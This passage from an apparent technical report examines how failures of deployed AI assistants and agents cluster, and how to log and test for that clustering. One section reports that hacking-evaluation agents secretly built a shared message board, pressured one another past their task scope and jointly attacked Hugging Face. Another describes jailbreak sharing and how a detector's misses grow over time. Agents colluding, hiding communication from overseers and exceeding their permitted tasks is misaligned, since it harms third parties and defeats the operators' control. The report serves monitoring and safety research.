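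Incident-reporting rules can also miss such a wave. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, assess incidents one at a time. Any single altered picture might rank as moderately severe. The researchers tested a procedure that groups incidents with a common root cause, and the Grok case qualified for escalation only when its incidents were grouped.

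Both routes were probably at work in the Grok wave. The permissive system everyone used and Musk's post, which reached a very large audience at once, were both shared causes. But Grok's account also posted its images publicly, often in reply to the original photograph, where other users could see that such requests worked. The Guardian reported on a sample of roughly 500 posts in which users coached one another on what to ask for. When one person's image gave another person the idea, one failure triggered the next through human imitation, though the daily totals do not show how often that happened.

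People exchange jailbreaks in much the same way. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer requests it has learned to refuse. A universal jailbreak works with almost any harmful request, which makes it worth sharing. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Some of the jailbreaks came from a collection of those found in use, and others from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them.

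The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With 1,000 jailbreak attempts a month, that would mean 55 misses instead of 2. These misses are likely to come in clusters, because a detector that misses a new wording once will tend to miss it whenever someone copies it. An operator who counted only detected jailbreaks would see the count fall slightly as misses increased.

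A detector that retrained itself every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period and raised a false alarm on one harmless prompt in 1,000. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, so the detector could still recognize them and learn from the differences. It would not work for an entirely new kind of attack, since the detector would label it harmless and then train on that mistake. For those attacks, the researchers built a second monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall, 4.1% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but found some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed.

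This dataset is better evidence of drift than of bursts. The researchers did not have dated uses of the JailbreakChat prompts, so they used each prompt's votes on the site to simulate how often it appeared on a given day. Any surge in that part of the data reflects popularity among voters, who may not behave like attackers. The prompts are also three years old, and the study assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

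### Failures that pass from agent to agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and began doing so. Hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

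In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how this developed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand agent transcripts.

| Date | What happened on the message board |
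|---|---|
| July 8, evening | One agent posts a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents have sent over 1,000 messages. |
| July 9 | About ten hours after the first message, an agent joins that will hand out hundreds of assignments to others. |
| July 10 | OpenAI launches more agents, and some agents on the board turn to Hugging Face. |
| July 11 | OpenAI launches further agents. One agent posts a method of attack, another confirms it, and hundreds switch to the attack. Messages peak. |
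| July 12, morning | Many runs have ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and the attack slows. |
| July 13, late | Activity on the board falls sharply. |

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

These numbers are good evidence that the behavior spread between agents. No agent's task included attacking Hugging Face, the agents had many different tasks, and most of those that joined did so soon after they encountered the board. The investigators also traced individual chains of instruction and found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to the one coordinator that joined on July 9. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an exchange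 in which an agent noted in its reasoning that an action was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A shared cause initially brought many of these agents to the board. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. It seems that agents with tasks they could not solve looked for another way and found each other, and that the messages then led them to join the attack. The number of participants also grew partly because OpenAI kept launching agents while the board was active, which exposed more agents to it. A contagion model fitted to the number of participants would have to account for both the shared cause and the new launches, or it would attribute too much of the growth to the messages.

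An accidental experiment supports this reading. Before the July board, an agent had left a note for others in the same service on May 12, and a board had developed there in May and June. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the board. The evaluations resumed on July 8, and agents had a new board running that evening. The rebuild had removed the earlier agents' messages, but the tasks were still unsolved, and agents could still find a way to write where others would read.

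OpenAI was slow to connect the evidence. One internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were communicating on this scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eleven days after the first message on the July board and 68 days after the May note. The company linked its agents to the attack a day later.

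This was an internal test with reduced safeguards, so it does not measure how often deployed agents influence each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its production systems would have detected the activity as unsafe, but Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check this. They warn that their reconstructed times may be slightly off. Such errors matter little for a sequence over five days, but they would matter for estimating how many minutes passed between reading a message and acting on it.

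A log of each agent's own failures would show several hundred agents going wrong on July 11. To see that the agents caused one another's failures, an operator also needs a record of which agent read which message, and when.

### Why a second provider is not an independent backup

An operator who worries about shared causes of failure might keep a model from another company as a backup, or use it to check the first model's answers. Either plan works best if the two models fail on different questions.

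Different language models often fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair, they took all the combinations of answers in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer.

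Some of that agreement is chance, since two weak models will often be wrong together and some wrong answers attract almost every model. The researchers therefore estimated how much agreement to expect from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers to each question. Their measure, κ, is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest excess possible:

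κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It is 0 if the pair agrees on wrong answers only as often as expected.

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions and at least one is wrong on 36%. If they choose the same answer half the time when both are wrong, the expected agreement is 2% out of 36%, or 5.6%. A κ of 0.14, typical in the study, would raise that agreement to about 19%. The two models would then share a wrong answer more than three times as often as independence predicts, so multiplying their error rates would greatly overstate the protection from using both.

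A model's provider is a poor guide to which other models it will fail with. Tieman and Markou cite earlier findings that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would imply. To find a better guide, they compared the models' writing. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts several times, then used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, to measure how much two models' answers had in common. Two texts share many patterns if they compress together into little more space than one of them alone. The researchers then corrected for similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

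Pairs of models with more distinct patterns shared fewer wrong answers. Mean κ was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most distinct. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers barely predicted shared failures by itself, as κ was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale. After the researchers controlled for meaning and for the models' ability, the rank correlation between distinctness and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four.

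The association is modest, so it can help an operator choose between candidate backups but offers no guarantee. Even the most distinct pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Comparing outputs can't explain why they agreed. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, but the study did not test it. The benchmarks also have fixed answers and involve no tools, so the figures may not carry over to agents. The figures describe failures on the same question rather than at the same time.

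How much a backup helps therefore depends on the fault. A backup running the same model on another company's servers would have helped against Anthropic's server faults of 2025. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither platform had the other two faults. When a mistake comes from the model itself, even another company's model may also miss it. If B reads a purchase date of 03/04 as March 4 when the customer means April 3, and the second company's model reads it the same way, the check will approve the wrong refund.

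## Building the failure log: what to count and on which clock

An operator can only tell a bad instruction from a mistake that spreads between customers if the log holds the right details, and most of those details cannot be recovered later. There is no accepted standard for what to record. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted guidelines, were often unsure what to monitor, and struggled to combine logs from different parts of their infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data after release, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues,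 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how to analyze the data. Operators therefore have to make these choices themselves, and several of the choices can create false bursts of failures in the log or hide real ones.

### What counts as one failure

Consider again the customer with the kettle, to whom assistant B gave two wrong answers before issuing a return label and putting a wrong note in her file. Suppose the cause was an edit to B's instructions, and that 39 other customers had the same experience that afternoon. The number of failures depends on the unit:

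| Unit | One customer | All 40 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Output or action | 4 | 160 |
| Decision that changes something outside the conversation | 2 | 80 |
| Conversation with at least one failure | 1 | 40 |
| Incident, meaning everything with one cause | 1 | 1 |

The number of incidents roughly indicates how many repairs the engineers must make, and the number of conversations how many customers need an apology. But a log with one row per conversation cannot show errors that follow one another within a conversation, and a log with one row per incident cannot show the burst. The safest choice is to log one row for each output or action, with identifiers for its conversation and, once somebody has found the cause, its incident. The operator can then calculate all four counts.

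The operator also has to decide whether the written definition of a failure includes the consequences of an earlier one. B failed four times with this customer if a failure is anything that contradicts the refund policy, but only once, in its first statement, under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used for their running totals. Including consequences makes failures look more contagious, because one mistake then guarantees several more. An operator can avoid choosing by logging all four and marking the last three as inherited.

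Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for such definitions: "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For B, the question might be "Among conversations in which a customer asks about a refund, in how many does B state or apply a wrong refund period each day?" To fill in the template, the operator must choose a unit and a denominator before seeing the data.

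The operator should also merge duplicate records by request or output identifier. If a customer's app resends a request after a timeout, B may answer twice although the customer sees one answer. A classifier and a complaint form may also both report the same reply. But if the customer asks again and B gives the same wrong answer, that counts as a second failure. An agent that repeats a forbidden action after an error message has also failed again.

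Duplicates left in the log look like triggered failures because each arrives just after its original. If one failure in ten leaves a second record, the log of a constant-rate Poisson process has a dispersion ratio of about 1.2, and an analyst might conclude that earlier failures triggered 9% of the recorded ones.

Merging failures by time is worse. Suppose the logging software drops any failure within fifteen minutes of the previous one, as some alerting tools do to avoid sending staff too many messages. On the working day described at the start, the log would show eight of A's ten failures but only four of B's ten. This would hide B's burst and make B look like the more reliable assistant.

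### Choosing the clock

Idle time can make regular failures look clustered. For example, an office assistant might receive 100 requests an hour from 09:00 to 17:00 and none overnight, and fail on every hundredth request. It would fail every hour from 10:00 to 17:00, then not again until 10:00 the next day.

| | Wall clock | Request clock |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between failures over 24 hours | Seven of 1 hour, one of 17 hours | Eight of 100 requests |
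| Mean gap | 3 hours | 100 requests |
| Standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean | 1.76 | 0 |

A Poisson process with a constant rate would give 1 in the last row. These failures are burstier than chance on the wall clock but perfectly regular on the request clock, which advances by one with each request.

The request clock can also hide a real burst. Suppose B normally handles 600 requests in a mid-afternoon hour and gets three wrong. One day, a run of confusing answers leads customers to ask again, so B handles 1,200 requests in that hour and gets six wrong. The failure rate per request is unchanged, but the number of failures per hour has doubled, and the failures caused the extra requests.

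The right clock for an analysis depends on what might be causing the failures. Wall time suits a cause like a search index that stays out of date for an hour, regardless of how many customers write in. Reviewers also work in wall time. Turns or agent steps suit errors that build on earlier parts of the conversation, because a customer's lunch break between two messages does not change the text the model receives. One exception is Anthropic's bug of March 2026, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Tokens are a better measure when requests differ greatly in size or when accuracy falls as the input grows longer.

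An operator can easily store all of these: the time, the running number of the request, the turn or step within the conversation, and the number of tokens so far. The time should be in a single standard such as UTC, because in local time the hour that repeats when clocks go back in autumn would appear to contain two hours' worth of failures. Rao and colleagues also write that in large groups of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The record of which agent read which message should therefore use message identifiers, since timestamps a few milliseconds apart may be in the wrong order.

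### Measuring exposure

The exposure for a particular kind of failure can be much smaller than total use. Suppose B sends 6,000 replies on an ordinary day, of which 200 concern refunds, and gets four of those 200 wrong. In the week after Christmas, 600 replies a day concern refunds and B gets twelve wrong, while total traffic rises only to 6,400. Refund errors as a share of all replies nearly triple, from 0.07% to 0.19%, but B is wrong on 2% of refund questions in both periods. An operator who divided by all replies would look for a new fault in B, when only the share of refund questions had changed.

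The operator needs details of successful replies as well as failed ones to be able to choose a denominator later. If 25 of 30 logged failures involved the price-lookup tool, the operator can't tell whether replies that use the tool fail more often than others without knowing how often B uses it. If storing every success is too expensive, the operator can store a random sample, as long as they record the sampling rate.

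The failures described in the previous section suggest which details to keep:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model and its standing instructions | Compare failure rates before and after a change |
| Server, platform and region | Find a fault that affects only part of the traffic |
| User and conversation | Distinguish forty customers with one failure each from one customer with forty |
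| Tools called, documents retrieved and notes read | Trace an error from one conversation to another |
| Version of the failure detector | Separate changes in detection from changes in the assistant |

Some of these fields can compromise users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing about that person. Replacing names with random codes therefore helps protect users but does not make a detailed log anonymous.

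### False alarms and misses

Most operators can't have people read every output, so they use a detector to select what enters the log. The detector may be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a second language model. Its mistakes change both the number of failures logged and how clustered they appear.

Take misses first. Let N be the number of failures in a day, with mean m and dispersion ratio F, so that its variance is Fm. Suppose the detector catches each failure with probability p, independently of the others. The mean number caught is pm. Its variance has two parts: p²Fm, from the variation in N, and p(1 − p)m, from the chance of catching or missing each failure. Dividing the sum by pm gives the dispersion ratio of the logged failures:

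1 + p(F − 1).

A ratio of 6, close to B's long-run value of 6.25, falls to 3.5 if the detector catches half of the failures and to 2 if it catches a fifth. If it catches 1%, the ratio is 1.05, and no realistic amount of data would distinguish that from a Poisson process. The same formula applies when an operator checks only a random fifth of all outputs to save money. An operator who knows p, the fraction of failures caught, can recover the original ratio of 6 from the observed 2, but the correction also multiplies the sampling error by five.

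An operator can avoid part of this loss by checking every output in a random fifth of *conversations*. If all of B's clustering came from successive errors within short conversations, the ratio would remain 6. If it came from wrong summaries that spread from one customer to another, the sample would still break up most clusters. To catch both kinds, an operator could check every output during a few randomly chosen hours, but would miss bursts at other times.

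False alarms dilute clustering further, because correct outputs so outnumber failures. Suppose B's detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct replies. Each day it flags 24 real failures and about 60 correct replies, so only 29% of its flags are right. If the false alarms are scattered at random, the dispersion ratio of the flags is

1 + q·p(F − 1),

where q is the share of flags that are right. With these numbers, a true ratio of 6 becomes about 2.1. If a person checks the flags and removes the false alarms, the ratio rises to 5.

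Both formulas assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. If the detector looks for "30 days" in replies about refunds, a promotion with free returns and 30-day delivery could set off a burst of false alarms. Misses can cluster too. Chakrabarti's detector was worse at catching the later fabrications in a series, so with that detector the true clustering would be stronger than the correction for p suggests.

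The operator also needs to know p, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. B's detector misses six failures a day among roughly 5,900 unflagged replies, or about one in 1,000, so someone who reads 500 of those replies will find half a miss on average. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers to check against as a separate barrier, since such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. User complaints are a poor substitute. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore automatic surveys and only unhappy users to respond.

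Even a good estimate of p goes out of date. If the detector's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% over six months, the log will record 18 failures a day for B instead of 24, even though B has not changed. The catch rate of Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector fell in this way while the detector itself stayed the same. Testing it every week on the same labelled examples would not have revealed the decline, because an unchanged classifier gives the same answers to the same examples. That test is still worth running when the detector is another company's language model, which may change without notice. Somebody has to label recent outputs to notice new kinds of failure.

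### When it happened and when someone noticed

Suppose B's operator audits the week's conversations every Friday and finds 40 failures that the detector missed. If the log records only when someone found each failure, all 40 fall on Friday, and the audit schedule creates a weekly burst in the log. Each entry therefore needs to record both when the failure happened and when someone found it.

Recording both times also lets the operator correct for failures that nobody has found yet. If staff usually find 60% of failures by the end of the next day, 18 known failures from yesterday suggest a true total of about 30 by the end of today. Without the correction, the most recent days look better than they were. The correction fails if detection speeds up or slows down, for example because a news story prompts customers to complain sooner.

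Operators should record corrections as new entries rather than edit old ones. To judge whether an alarm would have sounded in time, an analyst has to reconstruct what the operator knew at that point, excluding failures discovered later.

Regulators are interested in a third time, when the provider became aware of the incident. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a provider notices nothing for a month, the reporting period has not yet begun. These limits apply to serious harm, so a single wrong refund would not count. However, the Commission includes misclassifications and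 significant drops in accuracy among the malfunctions that could lead to such harm. The draft also restricts changes that could impair an investigation, such as modifying log files, before the authorities have been informed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Public incident databases as failure logs

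Researchers without access to an operator's log often use public databases of AI incidents, which editors or software compile mostly from news reports. These databases differ from failure logs in almost every respect discussed so far, although they resemble them in having dates and descriptions.

One record may cover a single harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two records for 2024, which they estimated covered two harms, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 records were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. These three presumably account for nearly all the harms estimated for 2025.

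Many incidents have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm to families had no obvious end. Other incidents, such as disinformation campaigns, are still going on when editors record them.

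*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents but could establish when the harm began for only 4,276. Where the date under which the database listed the incident was also available, it was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for the middle half of incidents the delay ranged from 5 to 485 days. A count of harms by starting date will therefore appear to fall in the latest months even if the true number is not falling.

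When Allmendinger and colleagues knew only the month or year in which a harm began, they used the first day of that month or year. This hardly affects their comparison with filings, which gave similar results with either kind of date. But an analyst looking for bursts would find a false one every January 1. It would be better to assign each such incident a random date within the known month or year, repeat the analysis many times and see whether the clustering persists.

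Listing dates have a different problem, because they depend on when the press reports incidents. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on press coverage. A widely read story about a chatbot may lead reporters to look for similar cases, so harms from several months enter a database in the same week. If an analyst fits a self-exciting model to those dates, as some researchers have done with public records, the branching ratio may partly measure how often one article leads to another.

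A rising count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these by estimating harm and exposure independently. They prefer direct measurements of each, then combinations of indirect ones, then experts' estimates. When the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues give no answer.

Databases also group reports into incidents, and the grouping rule affects how clustered the incidents appear. Allmendinger and colleagues first formed candidate groups of records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other. A language model then divided each group into separate incidents, counting a continuous episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one. Under that rule, the millions of images in the Grok wave could count as a single incident. The model was told to keep records separate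 when unsure, because losing an incident to a wrong merge is worse than keeping a duplicate. That is sensible for a catalogue, but in a study of bursts, a duplicate dated a few days after the original looks like a triggered event. An analyst should check whether the result holds under both a stricter and a looser grouping rule.

Language models increasingly classify the incidents too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two experts on ten reports from the AI Incident Database. The experts first worked separately, then agreed on a joint answer for each item as the standard for the models. The researchers measured agreement on ordered scales with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

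The two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the experts' low agreement on severity, but four of the eight scored below zero on the EU risk level. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classifications. But they had developed the clarifications on the same ten reports, and for most of the classifications a single report shifts the exact-match rate by ten percentage points. MIT presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one.

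Agreement seems to depend heavily on the question. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label who suffered a harm, what type it was and which organizations were responsible, with a supporting quotation for each label. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a related measure. Those labels mostly depend on what a report contains, whereas rating severity takes judgment.

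A model may also classify the same report differently from one run to the next. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same reports, average consistency was 94% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If an analyst counts only incidents above a severity threshold, an inconsistent model will add and remove events at random, which weakens real clustering in the log much as misses and false alarms do. Changing models partway through a series could create an artificial jump. MIT plans to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database with the new model and instructions.

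## Checking for clusters and correcting the error bars

An operator who has dated failures and a measure of exposure can check for clustering before fitting any model. The quickest check uses only daily totals. Suppose the daily failure totals in assistant B's log for ten days are 18, 22, 51, 30, 17, 25, 62, 28, 21 and 26.

### Daily counts

The dispersion ratio is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. For a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance equals the mean, so the ratio should be close to 1. B's ten counts have a mean of 30. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 1,968, so the variance is 1,968 / 9 = 218.7 and the ratio is 218.7 / 30 = 7.3.

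To test whether chance could produce this, the operator divides 1,968 by the mean instead, which gives 65.6. If the failures followed a Poisson process, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of days because the operator estimates the mean from the same data. It would exceed 16.9 one time in twenty and 65.6 about once in nine billion times.

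B's failures therefore do not follow a Poisson process with one constant rate, but they could still be independent if the rate changed. The month described earlier, in which a new model version raised the rate from 20 to 40 failures a day, would have a dispersion ratio of about 4.4 with no dependence between failures at all. Changes in traffic can have the same effect. Suppose B's replies on the ten days varied as follows:

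| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,200 | 5,800 | 9,600 | 6,000 | 4,400 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| Failures | 18 | 22 | 51 | 30 | 17 | 25 | 62 | 28 | 21 | 26 |
| Failures expected at 0.5% of replies | 26 | 29 | 48 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 31 | 30 | 27 | 29 |

B failed on 300 of 60,000 replies, or 0.5%. For each day, the operator now squares the difference between the actual and expected failures and divides by the expected number. These values add up to 38.6, still far above 16.9. Heavy traffic explains the 51 failures on day 3 but not the failures on day 7. Day 7 contributes 31.0 of the 38.6, so it is the day to investigate.

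Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, turn the dispersion ratio into a rough estimate of the branching ratio n. They take the long-run ratio for a Hawkes process given earlier, 1/(1 − n)², and solve it for n:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

For the ten raw counts, this gives 0.63. B's true value is 0.6, but ten days of data are too few to estimate it that precisely. Even if the daily counts were roughly normal, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.80.

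The estimate is too low when the counting windows are short, because some offspring fall into a later window than their parents. With a very long record of B's failures, daily counts would give 0.59 and hourly counts only 0.38. Longer windows reduce this bias but leave fewer counts for estimating the variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud recommend windows just long enough to contain most of the correlation.

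Calculating n for several window lengths is a useful check. B's estimate would level off at 0.6 as the windows grew. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that the estimate for S&P futures price changes instead kept rising towards 1. They warn that this implies a branching ratio of 1 only if the market is a Hawkes process. The same caution applies to an AI system, because in the month with the new model version the formula would give n = 0.53 even though no failure triggered another.

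### Gaps, crowded hours and the limits of a burst

Daily totals don't show when in the day failures happened. To check the timing within a day, the operator can divide the standard deviation of the gaps between failures by their mean. The result is 1 for a long record of a Poisson process and usually slightly less for a short one. On the working day at the start of this report, it was 0.68 for assistant A and 1.46 for B. Nine gaps are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result doesn't depend on their order. It would still have been 1.46 if B's seven short gaps had been scattered through the day instead of consecutive.

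A scan uses the order, because it searches for the window of a given length that contains the most failures. B's fullest hour began at 13:12 and contained seven of the day's ten failures. If ten failures fell at random over the eight hours, the chance that at least seven would fall in one particular hour, chosen in advance, would be about 1 in 25,000. But the operator chose this hour because it was full. The chance that *some* hour of the day, starting at any moment, would contain at least seven is

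(k/w − N − 1)·b + 2G = 0.0018, or about 1 in 550.

Here N is the total number of failures (ten), k is the number in the window (seven), and w is the fraction of the working day that the window covers (1/8). For a window chosen in advance, b is the probability that it contains exactly k failures, and G is the probability that it contains at least k. The formula is exact when k is more than half of N.

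Even this figure is too low if the operator picked the day because it looked like the worst of the month. The chance that at least one of thirty days would look this bad is roughly 5%, and trying several window lengths raises it further. To correct for the whole search, the operator can simulate thousands of months, each with the same number of failures as the real one, placed at random in proportion to exposure, and search each in exactly the same way. The corrected probability is the share of simulated months with a window at least as extreme as the one observed.

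The operator can mark where a burst begins and ends with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. In its simplest version, the operator chooses a usual rate and a burst rate, and an algorithm assigns each gap to one of them so that the total score is as low as possible. A gap adds more to the score under a rate that makes it less probable, and every switch to the burst rate adds a fixed penalty, so one short gap is rarely enough to count as a burst. With mean gaps of 48 and 12 minutes and a penalty of 2.3, using the burst rate for B's failures from 13:12 to 14:31 lowers the score by 4.8 before the penalty is added, so these failures form a burst. No run of short gaps at A lowers the score by enough to offset the penalty. The result depends on the penalty chosen, and the method does not estimate how likely such a burst would be by chance.

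### Why Poisson limits cause false alarms

Suppose B's operator wants an alarm when the daily count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. With the Poisson standard deviation of 5.5, the limit is 46. B's real standard deviation is much larger, because a day with one failure is likely to have others.

Laub and colleagues give the covariance between the failure rates at two moments τ hours apart:

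R(τ) = αβμ(2β − α) / (2(β − α)²) · exp(−(β − α)τ).

With B's values of μ = 0.5, α = 1.2 and β = 2, this is 2.625·exp(−0.8τ). The variance of the number of failures in W hours is the Poisson variance plus the covariance between all pairs of moments in that period:

mean + 2∫(W − τ)R(τ)dτ, with τ running from 0 to W.

For a day, W is 24 and the variance is 30 + 149.3 = 179.3. The standard deviation is 13.4, so the limit of 46 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean.

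If B's failures followed a Poisson process, the daily count would exceed 46 about once in 400 days. B's count actually exceeds 46 on about one day in nine, even when nothing about B has changed. Two of the ten days in the log, with 51 and 62 failures, would have set off the alarm. Those days may have had real bursts, and customers may have needed help, but an engineer looking for a new fault would probably have found none.

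Raising the limit to three of B's real standard deviations, or 70 failures, still leaves a false alarm about once in 100 days. For a normal distribution it would be once in 740. Large clusters make very high counts more common than the normal distribution predicts, so an operator should set the limit from past counts or a simulation. (Alarms that accumulate evidence over several days raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

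### A log with no failures

A period without failures can also be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose B's operator adds a new feature and sees no failures from it in 1,000 hours. If failures are a Poisson process with rate λ, the chance of this is exp(−1000λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 0.003. The operator can then say with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most 0.003 an hour, or about 26 failures a year.

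In a Hawkes process, offspring failures need a parent, so a period without failures shows only that no parent failure occurred. The limit of 0.003 therefore applies to the baseline rate μ, not the mean rate, which is μ/(1 − n). The mean rate could be as high as 0.0075 an hour (66 failures a year) if n is 0.6, or 0.03 an hour (263 a year) if n is 0.9. A log without failures contains no information about n, so the operator has to estimate it from other data, such as the failures of an older feature.

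Shared causes can make the gap much larger. Suppose the feature's price index goes out of date once every 2,000 hours on average, causing 300 wrong prices each time. The chance of a clean 1,000 hours is 61%, yet the mean rate is 0.15 failures an hour, fifty times the Poisson limit. The clean record puts an upper limit on how often bursts begin. To get a limit on the failure rate, the operator must multiply that by the average burst size, which can't be estimated from the clean record.

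Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant. They found that when software passes every test, assuming the tests are independent can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Software with too high a probability of failure may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. Their alternative lets assessors state how much they doubt independence, then derives a cautious limit that allows for that doubt.

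*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a system that has never failed in operation can sometimes justify less confidence that its failure probability is below a given limit than a system that has failed. A plausible explanation is that strongly correlated tests tend to produce unbroken runs of successes, and when tests are that correlated, thousands of them may provide little more information than one. A failure among the successes is evidence against such a strong correlation. The paper also finds cases where assuming independence makes almost no difference, so an assessor cannot apply one standard correction to every system.

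### How much a large fleet adds

Large fleets seem to offer an easy way to collect more data. If 1,000 agents run for a day, the operator has 1,000 agent-days, but these are worth less than they appear if the agents tend to fail together. Let m be the number of agents, p the chance that an agent fails on a given day, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The variance of the share that fail is

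p(1 − p)/m · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first part is the variance for independent agents. The fleet therefore gives as precise an estimate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, this is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. Ten thousand agents would be worth 99, and no fleet with this correlation could be worth more than 100. Watching the fleet for another day would add far more information than buying another 1,000 agents, provided the conditions that make agents fail together vary from day to day.

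Even a correlation of 0.01 can matter. If each agent fails on 2% of days, then when one agent fails, another's chance of failing that day is about 3%. The expected number of failing agents across the fleet is still 20 a day, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14.7.

The correlation also doesn't show how the failures coincide. A correlation of about 0.01 could come from ordinary variation, with 10 agents failing on one day and 40 on another, or from agents that are independent except on one day in 5,000 (about once in fourteen years), when a shared fault stops all 1,000. An operator would need very different precautions for the second pattern, but would probably see no sign of it in several years of data. To assess that risk, the operator has to look for components that all the agents depend on.

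### Sampling the same prompt many times

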